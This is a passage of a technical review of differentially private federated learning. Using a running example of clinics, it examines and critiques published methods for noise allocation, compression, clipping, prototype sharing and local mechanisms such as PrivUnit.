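4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation c × sensitivity / (epsilon × divergence), where c is a constant that depends on epsilon, delta and B. Layers that resemble the global model get more noise.

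LaDP-FL had the highest accuracy in the CIFAR-10 comparison. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet-18 reached 41.8% with LaDP-FL at a per-round epsilon of 0.2 and 61.8% at 0.5, compared with 10.1% and 41.2% with fixed noise. The paper's headline improvement of 103% is an average of relative gains, inflated by cases where the competing method barely learned. For example, a small network on CIFAR-100 scored 1.2% with fixed noise and 15.7% with LaDP-FL.

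These results have little bearing on local DP. A layer sent without noise is an exact function of the client's records, so no finite epsilon holds for it. Li and colleagues argue from intuition, without a bound, that attackers can extract little from layers with small weights. The layers and noise levels are also chosen from private weights without any privacy protection. The threat model assumes a fully trusted server, so the guarantee is meant to protect against other clients.

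The reported noise is also far too small for the stated epsilon. With a learning rate of 0.1, two epochs and a clipping norm of 20, the paper's formula gives a sensitivity of 8. With that sensitivity and an epsilon of 0.2, its theorem requires noise of at least 57 per parameter. The noise vectors reported for LaDP-FL have a total length of 275,447 over 400 rounds, or about 690 per round. Adding noise of 57 to only about 150 parameters would produce a vector that long. Either nearly all of the 11 million parameters received no noise, or the noise was much weaker than the theorem requires.

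This probably explains how the method could have less noise and a lower reported cumulative epsilon than the fixed-noise method. For the same uploads, less noise means a larger epsilon, unless the accounting leaves out the layers that got no noise. Delta was 0.02 per round, which adds up to 0.8 over 40 replies and allows almost any leak.

### Dividing a fixed budget among layers

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection*, kept the total fixed and gave every layer some noise. If the client clips layer i separately, so that its sensitivity is s_i, and adds noise sigma_i, the guarantee is the same as that of a single Gaussian mechanism as long as the sum of

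s_i² / sigma_i²

over all layers stays within a fixed limit. This is the rule for replies applied to layers, and each layer uses a share of the budget.

The paper defines a layer's signal-to-noise ratio as s_i² / (d_i × sigma_i²), where d_i is the number of parameters in the layer. Maximising the sum of these ratios would give the entire budget to the smallest layer, and noise would overwhelm the signal in the others. Tan and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the inverse ratios, which penalises a very low ratio in any layer. Each layer's best share of the budget is then proportional to the square root of its size.

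Suppose the clinics' model has one layer of 9,216 parameters and another of 784, and each clinic clips both to the same length. The square roots of the layer sizes are 96 and 28, so the larger layer gets 96/124, or 77%, of the privacy budget. If both layers started with the same noise per parameter, 0.086, the larger layer's noise falls to 0.069 and the smaller layer's rises to 0.128. The length of the whole noise vector falls by 12%, from 8.6 to 7.5.

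The federated tests had 500 clients with uneven data, 10% of which took part in each round. They used the client-level DP setting of Geyer, Klein and Nabi, where a trusted server adds the noise. Every method had the same total privacy budget, an epsilon of 3 and a delta of 0.00001. The table compares equal clipping, which gives every layer the same clipping norm, with median clipping, which sets each layer's norm in proportion to its median gradient length.

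| Budget share of each layer | MNIST, equal clipping | MNIST, median clipping | Fashion-MNIST, equal clipping | Fashion-MNIST, median clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise on every parameter | 93.9% | 94.8% | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Proportional to layer size | 93.7% | 94.8% | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Proportional to the square root of layer size | 94.9% | 95.4% | 77.2% | 79.0% |
| No division: one clipping norm for the whole update | 95.2% | 95.2% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

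The square-root rule was the best way to divide the budget, but with equal clipping it did worse than ordinary clipping of the whole update on both datasets. It did better only with median clipping, by 0.2 points on MNIST, which is within the spread between runs, and by 1.1 points on Fashion-MNIST. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that median clipping has no privacy guarantee, because the medians come from private gradients. Median clipping also gives the whole update a smaller clipping norm than equal clipping does, so some of its advantage may come from the tighter clipping. A clinic that must count every choice based on private data against its privacy budget therefore has no good evidence yet for dividing its noise by layer. Sending fewer parameters is a more direct way to shorten the noise vector.

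### Clients with different budgets

Clients can use different values of epsilon. A clinic that wants an epsilon of 0.5 can add noise of 0.172 while others keep an epsilon of 1 and noise of 0.086. The server must then choose a weight for each reply. If client i adds noise sigma_i and its reply has weight w_i, with the weights summing to 1, the variance of the averaged noise is the sum of w_i² × sigma_i². This variance is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/sigma_i².

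Suppose 50 of the 100 clinics in a round choose an epsilon of 0.5 and the rest choose 1.

| How the server combines the replies | Averaged noise |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0136 |
| Only the 50 clinics with an epsilon of 1 | 0.0121 |
| Weights proportional to 1/variance | 0.0109 |

With equal weights, including the stricter clinics makes the average noisier than leaving them out. With the best weights, they reduce the noise but receive only 20% of the total weight. If their patients differ from those of the other clinics, the model will fit them less well. An operator who cares about those patients may accept more noise to avoid this bias.

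The same formula applies when clinics hold different numbers of records. At the same epsilon, a clinic with 1,000 records needs half as much noise as one with 500, so its variance-minimising weight is four times as large, rather than twice as large as in Federated Averaging. A clinic must choose its epsilon without looking at its records, because a small epsilon could otherwise reveal that the records are unusually sensitive.

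Privacy budgets can also differ between patients. In personalised differential privacy, which Jorgensen and co-authors introduced, each person states their own privacy requirement. A clinic could keep its noise the same and meet a patient's requirement by clipping that patient's gradient to a length of 0.5 instead of 1. The patient's epsilon would fall to about 0.5, provided the clinic clipped any record that replaced the patient's to the same length. However, the model would learn less from that patient.

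### Clients that report through regions

In a hierarchical network, clients send their updates to regional aggregators, which pass only the regional totals to a central server. For privacy against the central server, this works like secure aggregation. If 25 clinics in a region reply in each round, each needs only a fifth of the full local noise, or 0.017. If four reply, each needs half, or 0.043. A single noise level for the whole network has to be high enough for the smallest region, so clients in larger regions add more noise than they need.

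Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, calculate the noise level for each region that minimises the worst privacy loss for a given amount of noise in the global model. For clients of equal size, the noise per client is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the number of clients in the region. Compared with even noise, the share of noise variance saved is

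1 − (number of regions × size of the smallest region) / N.

In one test, 96 organisations formed regions of 60, 20, 8, 4 and 4, for a saving of 79%. All of them took part in all ten rounds, and the guarantee covered each organisation's whole dataset. They trained only a small classifier with 66 parameters on features from an existing network. At a worst-case epsilon of 0.99, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 84.3% on CIFAR-10 grouped into two classes, and from 65.2% to 77.4% on a two-class version of AG News, a set of news articles. When all regions were the same size, the gain was exactly zero, as the formula predicts.

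The comparison held only the worst epsilon in the network constant, so other organisations' epsilons could change. The saving comes from organisations that previously had more protection than the target. The table shows each organisation's epsilon against the central server, taken from the paper, and against its own regional aggregator, calculated with the paper's formula.

| Organisations in region | Central server, even noise | Central server, reallocated | Regional aggregator, even noise | Regional aggregator, reallocated |
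|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Regional aggregators see individual messages, so lowering a client's noise weakens its protection against them. Rangwala and colleagues state this limitation and suggest secure aggregation within each region. Without secure aggregation, a clinic that trusts no outside party gains nothing from the hierarchy and still needs noise of 0.086.

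When organisations differ in size, the best noise level depends on the largest member's share of a region's total weight. When sizes varied about tenfold, the full calculation beat a rule based only on region size by about four points on the most uneven network, for both images and text.

### Counting noise that is already in the model

The global model that a client receives already contains noise from earlier rounds. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Differentially Private Hyperdimensional Computing* (Jalil Piran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts this noise toward the amount each client must add. Its method, FedHDPrivacy, converts each record into a list of h numbers, each +1 or −1, and adds up the lists for each class. It assigns a new record to the class whose total the record most resembles. One record can change a class total by a vector of length sqrt(h), which the paper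 uses as the sensitivity.

All N clients reply in every round, each using L new records. In round r, the total noise in a client's model must have variance

(2h/epsilon²) × ln(1.25 × ((r − 1) × N × L + L)).

According to the paper, averaging leaves the global model with noise of variance

(2h/(N × epsilon²)) × ln(1.25 × ((r − 2) × N × L + L)),

and the client adds only the difference. After 50 rounds, the added variance was 80% of the required variance with 5 clients and 90% with 10. With 100 clients the credit would be about 1%.

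The paper reports that each client's noise rises with the number of clients, although a local guarantee with a fixed delta requires no such increase. The paper sets delta to 1 divided by the number of records that have entered the model so far, so adding clients lowers delta and raises the logarithm in the formulas. The credit also shrinks as 1/N. With 50 new records per client per round, going from 10 to 100 clients raises the noise that each client adds in round 50 by about 16%. The smaller delta alone would raise it by about 11%, and the smaller credit accounts for the rest.

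The credit is valid only against someone who has not seen the previous global model, but the server and every client have it. The server can subtract that model from a client's upload, which leaves the client's new contribution protected only by the newly added noise. With 5 clients, the credit lowers the noise by about 11%, which raises the client's epsilon against the server by about 12%.

The formula for the noise in the global model is also wrong. All the clients start from the same noisy model, so the noise they inherit is identical and does not cancel when the server averages their uploads. A correct formula would give a higher noise level in the model after every round, which would let the clients add less noise of their own. With 5 clients, the variance they had to add would fall to a few per cent of the required level after 20 rounds, and the server could recover their updates almost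 exactly.

In the paper's main test, eight clients sorted drilled holes into three classes by how far their diameters deviated from the norm. After ten rounds, FedHDPrivacy reached 70.7% at an epsilon of 10, compared with 54.8% for the best competitor. The paper gives no privacy budget for the competitors, which also used different kinds of model, so the test did not compare methods at a fixed budget or isolate the effect of the credit.

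The decentralised version removes the server and goes much further with the credit. In PrivateDFL, which Jalil Piran, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy*, clients form a ring and pass a single model around it. The client that takes the first turn adds the full noise. The client that takes turn t adds noise with variance of only

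(2h/epsilon²) × ln(t/(t − 1)).

If each client holds 500 records and the paper's delta coefficient is 0.001, the standard deviation of the noise at turn 100 is 2.7% of its value at turn 1. The paper concludes that the total noise grows with the logarithm of the number of turns, instead of slightly faster than the number of turns.

It also wrongly infers that clients are protected against an observer who sees every model passed between them, because each model is differentially private on its own. The observer can subtract the model from turn 99 from the model from turn 100, which leaves the hundredth client's contribution and the small amount of noise that client added. At the paper's target epsilon of 0.4, that client's actual epsilon against this observer is about 15 at a delta of 0.00001. Composition has to cover all the messages an observer sees together, including any noise they share.

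PrivateDFL scored 95.7% on MNIST, 88.5% on recordings of spoken letters and 94.3% on movement data from wearable sensors. The best competitors, trained on pooled data with standard private methods, reached 79.6%, 25.6% and 79.5%. Every method had the same stated epsilon of 0.4, but only the competitors added enough noise to guarantee it against an observer who sees every step. A fair test would have each PrivateDFL client add the full noise for its own contribution, regardless of the noise already in the model.

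## Can clients send less, so that less noise is needed?

A client adds noise to every parameter it sends, so the total noise grows with the size of the model. Sending fewer parameters reduces the noise, but this helps only if those parameters hold most of the useful signal and the client can find them without using much of its privacy budget. Choosing them at random gains nothing. The most promising approach is to start from a publicly pretrained model, freeze most of it and train only a small part.

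### The length of the noise

Clipping limits the length of a whole update, so the noise on each parameter does not depend on how many parameters there are. The length of the whole noise vector does. For the clinics, the averaged noise has a length of

0.0086 × sqrt(d).

The noise in the averaged gradient has length 0.86 for a model with 10,000 parameters, 8.6 for one with a million and about 28 for ResNet-18, which has 11 million. Without noise, the averaged gradient is never longer than 1, so the noise is always longer than the gradient once the model has more than about 13,500 parameters. Training can still make progress on larger models because the noise points in a new random direction every round while the gradient changes slowly, but it needs smaller steps and ends further from the best model.

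### Four ways to send 100 numbers instead of 10,000

Suppose the clinics' gradient has length 1 and its 100 largest coordinates hold half of its squared length. The table compares sending the full gradient with four ways of sending 100 numbers per clinic. All the clinics send the same coordinates in a given round.

| What the clinics send | Signal per round | Averaged noise per round | Rounds that update a given parameter |
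|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 parameters | 1 | 0.86 | 200 |
| 100 random coordinates, clipped to length 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0086 | 2 |
| The 100 largest coordinates, if finding them cost nothing | 0.71 | 0.086 | 200, if they stay the largest |
| 100 fixed directions that hold half the squared length | 0.71 | 0.086 | 200 |
| 100 random coordinates of an update that already has noise | 0.1 | 0.086 | 2 |

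A random 1% of the coordinates holds about 1% of the squared length, so the clinics can clip that part to 0.1 instead of 1 and add a tenth of the noise to each number. Each value the server receives then has a hundredth of the variance, but the server receives only a hundredth as many values for each parameter. The two effects cancel, so the clinics save only bandwidth. If they add noise first and drop coordinates afterwards, they keep the full noise on each number and lose 99% of the information.

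Fixed directions help if they capture much more of the gradient than random ones would. The clinics could use public data to find such directions, but training can then move the model only along them, so it may never reach the best parameters.

The largest coordinates are hard to find privately. A clinic could use 10% of its privacy allowance to add noise to its whole update and pick the 100 largest results. The noise would be 0.27 per parameter, while a typical large coordinate is 0.07, so each large coordinate would have a 1.3% chance of selection, compared with 1% if the clinic picked at random.

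The server can choose the coordinates much better, with no extra privacy loss. In an average over 100 clinics, the noise is 0.0086, so a coordinate of 0.07 is about eight times as large as the noise. The server could pick the largest coordinates from earlier noisy averages and ask every clinic to send only those. This works while the same coordinates stay important, so the clinics would occasionally have to send full updates to check.

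### Letting each client choose its own coordinate

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *FedSel*, study private selection by the clients themselves. In their setting each client computes a gradient from one record, and the guarantee has to cover any two gradients with delta = 0. A client sends a single coordinate per reply:

1. It adds its new gradient to the parts of earlier gradients that it has not yet sent.
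2. It spends part of its budget, epsilon₁, on choosing a coordinate, with a preference for large values.
3. It spends the rest, epsilon₂, on randomising the value of that coordinate, and sends the result.

Liu and colleagues test three ways of making the choice. The exponential mechanism ranks the coordinates by size and gives higher ranks a higher probability. Perturbed encoding marks the k largest coordinates, flips each mark with some probability, and picks at random among those marked after the flips. Perturbed sampling picks from the k largest with probability

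e^epsilon₁ × k / (d − k + e^epsilon₁ × k),

and from the others otherwise.

By default, selection uses 10% of the privacy budget and k is a tenth of d. With a total epsilon of 2 and one reply per client, epsilon₁ is 0.2, and perturbed sampling picks one of the k largest coordinates 12% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice.

Despite this weak preference, accuracy was 1.4 to 8.3 points higher than with the best method that picks coordinates at random. These tests used logistic regression and support vector machines with 32 to 123 parameters on bank, census, network-traffic and synthetic data. Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by spending privacy budget on selection. They compared each method with a version that received epsilon₁ on top of the normal budget. Taking epsilon₁ out of the normal budget usually lowered accuracy by less than a point, and by 2.2 points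 at most.

Selection probably explains only part of the gain. The random method multiplies each value by d so that the average has the right size, which also multiplies the noise by d. FedSel leaves out this multiplication. Because the tests used the same learning rate for both methods, the random method took much noisier steps. A smaller learning rate could have removed much of that disadvantage.

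The same difference explains FedSel's theoretical advantage. For clients that reply once, the bound on the noise is proportional to sqrt(d × ln d) / (epsilon × sqrt(K)) for the random method and to sqrt(ln d) / (epsilon × sqrt(K × d)) for FedSel, which is smaller by a factor of d. FedSel's bound also covers only the difference between the noisy average and the average of the selected coordinates, so it leaves out the error from coordinates that clients did not send.

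Liu and colleagues also tested random projection, which compresses the gradient to a tenth of its size by mixing its coordinates. It lowered the noise, but the error from reconstructing the gradient ruined the accuracy.

### Compressing after adding noise

Compression can save bandwidth even when it does not reduce the noise needed. However, if a client rounds an update and then adds ordinary Gaussian noise, the noise turns the rounded values back into long decimals and the saving is lost, as Mohammadi, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Differential Privacy Meets Federated Learning under Communication Constraints*. If the client adds the noise first, it can then compress the message without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the message is already private.

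*SoteriaFL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses this order. Each client keeps a reference vector that starts at zero. In every round, it computes a gradient, adds Gaussian noise, subtracts the reference and compresses the difference. It then moves the reference towards the noisy gradient, and the server adjusts its copy of the average reference in the same way. As the reference approaches the gradient, the difference shrinks, so compressing it causes less error.

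The guarantee is at record level, although the paper describes it as protection "at the client level", because neighbouring datasets differ in one record. For non-convex losses, the bound on the average squared gradient length is of the order of

sqrt((1 + omega) × d × ln(1/delta)) / (epsilon × n × sqrt(N)).

Omega measures the error from compression. If a client sends k random coordinates out of d, 1 + omega equals d/k. Without compression, 1 + omega equals 1. If clients send 5% of their coordinates, the bound is therefore 4.5 times as high as without compression. Each client uploads about 89 times less over the whole run, because each message is 20 times smaller and the number of rounds in the theorem is 4.5 times smaller. The abstract's claim that compression sacrifices no accuracy holds only if the compression factor is treated as a constant.

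Subtracting the reference would hardly help the clinics. With 10,000 parameters, the noise in a clinic's message has a length of 8.6, and the gradient has a length of at most 1. A perfect reference would remove just over 1% of the squared length that the compression distorts. Subtraction helps more when clients hold many records per parameter, because the gradient is then larger relative to the noise.

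The experiments used ten clients, each sending 5% of its coordinates, with epsilon from 1 to 16 and a delta of 0.001. For both logistic regression and a small neural network, the uncompressed methods learned faster per round, while the compressed ones learned more per bit sent. SoteriaFL usually did better than direct compression without a reference.

### Choosing the clipping norm

The clinics have so far clipped every gradient to C = 1. A smaller C reduces the noise in proportion, but it also shortens some patients' gradients more than others, which biases the average.

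Suppose that 450 of a clinic's patients have a common condition and gradients of length 0.5, all pointing the same way. The other 50 have a rare condition and gradients of length 4, at right angles to the first group's. The table shows what each group contributes to the average and the length of the averaged noise for 10,000 parameters, if all the clinics have similar patients.

| Clipping norm (C) | Common condition | Rare condition | Averaged noise |
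|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.21 |

Lowering the clipping threshold C from 4 to 0.5 cuts both the noise and the rare patients' contribution to an eighth. Below 0.5, clipping shortens every gradient, so lowering C further shrinks signal and noise by the same factor, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

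Sending fewer parameters can reduce bias as well as noise, because the best C depends on the number of parameters. With 100 parameters instead of 10,000, the noise at C = 4 would be 0.34, so the clinics could leave the rare patients' gradients unclipped.

Bounds that assume a known limit on the gradient's length, such as SoteriaFL's theorem, leave this bias out. The paper's experiments clip gradients to 0.5 or 1 because the true limit is hard to find and can be large for neural networks. The clinics should choose C with public data or the private adjustment from the previous section.

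### Keeping part of the model at home

Clinics can share some layers and keep the rest local. If they share only the 784-parameter layer of the two-layer model from the previous section, the averaged noise falls from 0.86 to 0.24. The local layer needs no noise because it never leaves the clinic, but it is trained only on that clinic's data.

However, training a private layer on the same records weakens the guarantee for the shared one. Changing one record can change the private layer, which in turn changes the shared-layer gradients of all the other patients. In the worst case, their average can change by 2C instead of 2C/n. A clinic can avoid this by training its private layer after its last upload, or by adding noise to that layer's training too.

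Low-rank adapters also reduce the number of trainable parameters. The client freezes a large matrix of weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million parameters, but an adapter of rank 4 has only 8,000. If the clinics trained and shared only the adapter, the averaged noise would have a length of 0.77 instead of 8.6.

Freezing weights works only if they are already good, so these methods usually start from a model trained on public data. A ten-class linear classifier on 512 features from such a model has 5,130 parameters and an averaged noise of 0.61. Rangwala and colleagues trained a two-class classifier with only 66 parameters.

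### Sending class averages

Clients can also send prototypes instead of gradients or weights. A prototype is the average of a network's features over all of a client's records in one class. Wang and colleagues used prototypes to fine-tune a pretrained image model. The main network stays frozen, and each client trains small adapters and a classifier but never uploads them. In each round, the clients upload 512 numbers per class, and the server combines them into global prototypes that guide local training.

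The ordinary private version clips each record's features to length R and adds the same amount of noise to every dimension. Wang and colleagues propose VPDR, which uses 10% of epsilon to pick the 20% of feature dimensions that best separate the classes, and adds less noise to those. It also trains the network to produce features with lengths close to R, so that clipping changes them less.

The main tests had four clients, each with images from a different source, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in the PACS collection. Training ran for 20 rounds with a delta of 0.00001. The table shows average accuracy with FedProto, one of six prototype methods in the comparison.

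| Dataset | Even noise, epsilon = 1 | VPDR, epsilon = 1 | Even noise, epsilon = 0.5 | VPDR, epsilon = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.4% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Office–Caltech | 90.8% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| PACS | 90.6% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 92.1% |

The prototypes probably contributed little to these figures, which are surprisingly high for four clients with such small budgets. Suppose a client has 50 records in a class. One record can change that class's average by 0.04 × R, so 20 replies at epsilon = 1 require noise of 0.86 × R per number. Over 512 numbers, the noise is about 19 times as long as the longest possible prototype, and it is still ten times as long after averaging four clients. Halving epsilon doubles the noise, but it lowered the accuracy with even noise by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from the pretrained network and from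 each client's training on its own data.

If the noise followed the paper's theorem, VPDR's choice of dimensions cannot explain its gains either. With the default settings, the theorem requires Laplace noise with a scale of about 4,100 on scores between 0 and 0.1, so the choice is essentially random. The new noise allocation also nearly doubles the total noise variance. Even so, reallocating the noise alone raised accuracy on Office–Caltech by 2.2 points, which again suggests that accuracy depends little on the prototypes.

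The noise also doesn't guarantee the stated epsilon. The clients train their adapters on private records without noise, then use those adapters to compute the next round's features. Replacing one record can therefore change every other record's features, as with a private layer, but the noise only covers the change in that record's own features. The guarantee would hold if the clients computed the prototypes with the frozen public network alone. Wang and colleagues also chose R by searching four values, without counting this against the privacy budget.

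VPDR improved accuracy only slightly on data that were easy to classify. In a test with 20 clients at epsilon = 1, a pretrained RoBERTa language model sorted news articles into four topics. VPDR raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 90.2% when the clients had similar mixes of topics, and from 34.3% to 37.0% when the mixes were very uneven.

Pretraining on public data is the most likely source of the high accuracy, but the tables include no runs that leave out pretraining, noise or communication between clients. Comparing such runs would show how much of the accuracy came from the public data and how much from what the clients learned from each other.

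### Hiding a whole client with PrivUnit

Model size matters even more when the guarantee has to hide a client's whole dataset. To hide an update of length 1, a clinic that replies once would need Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5 per parameter under the exact condition. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the noise would have a total length of about 750.

Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) designed a mechanism for this case, called PrivUnit, in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*. The client splits its update into a direction and a length. It treats the direction as a point on a sphere and, with probability p, sends a random point from a cap around it. Otherwise it sends a random point from the rest of the sphere. It multiplies the chosen point by a constant so that the messages average out to the true direction. It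 randomises the length separately, by rounding it to one of several levels and sometimes reporting a different level.

PrivUnit's expected squared error is on the order of d/epsilon when epsilon is above 1, and d/epsilon² when epsilon is below 1. The error is on the order of d × ln(1/delta) / epsilon² for the classical Gaussian mechanism and d²/epsilon² for Laplace noise. PrivUnit also needs no delta. At epsilon = 1, with a cap that covers half the sphere, a clinic would send a vector about 270 times as long as its update, compared with 750 times for Gaussian noise. Even with PrivUnit, the server would need about 73,000 replies in a round to bring the averaged error down to the length of the update.

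Later work makes PrivUnit easier to use but does not remove the dependence on d. *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) approximates the sphere with a Gaussian distribution, which makes it easy to find the best cap size and p. *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (2023) first projects the update onto a random low-dimensional subspace. This reduces communication and keeps the error near the optimum, but does not lower it below the optimum, just as sending random coordinates did not help the clinics.

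Since the error cannot fall much further, researchers have raised epsilon instead. In a simulation by Bhowmick and colleagues with 500 parameters and 100,000 records, private training did no better than guessing unless epsilon was at least an eighth of the number of parameters, or about 63. For neural networks, they used far larger values for each reply, plus an epsilon of 10 for the length of the update.

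| Task | Parameters trained | Epsilon for the direction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, from scratch | 3.3 million | 50–500 |
| CIFAR-10 images, from scratch | 1.1 million | 100–5,000 |
| Flickr images, last layers of a pretrained network | 1.3 million | 50–5,000 |
| Next-word prediction, pretrained on Wikipedia | 13.4 million | 100–10,000 |

Accuracy came close to that of training without privacy only at the large epsilon values. For MNIST at an epsilon of 500, each message was still about 58 times as long as the true direction, and averaging 200 messages left an error about four times as long as that direction. Pretraining did not make small values workable here, probably because the clients still trained more than a million parameters.

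Bhowmick and colleagues argue that an epsilon of 500 can still prevent reconstruction, even though the usual limit on an observer's odds offers no protection at that level. If an observer's best guess had a probability p₀ of being close to the truth before the message, that probability is at most e^epsilon × p₀ afterwards. In high dimensions p₀ can be tiny. For a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, the chance of guessing it to within about 73 degrees is below e^−471, and it is still below e^−71 after a message with an epsilon of 400. *sqSGD* (2022) adopts the same argument and deliberately uses large epsilons.

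The argument depends on the observer knowing very little in advance, as Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge. The observers they have in mind are employees of the company that runs the training, and they add central DP noise to protect clients from outsiders who know more. Observers of a clinic's patients often know more too. Someone who only has to decide whether one patient has diabetes starts with a p₀ of at least one half. Even with an epsilon as low as 50, the upper bound on the probability of a correct guess is then far above 1, so it gives no guarantee.
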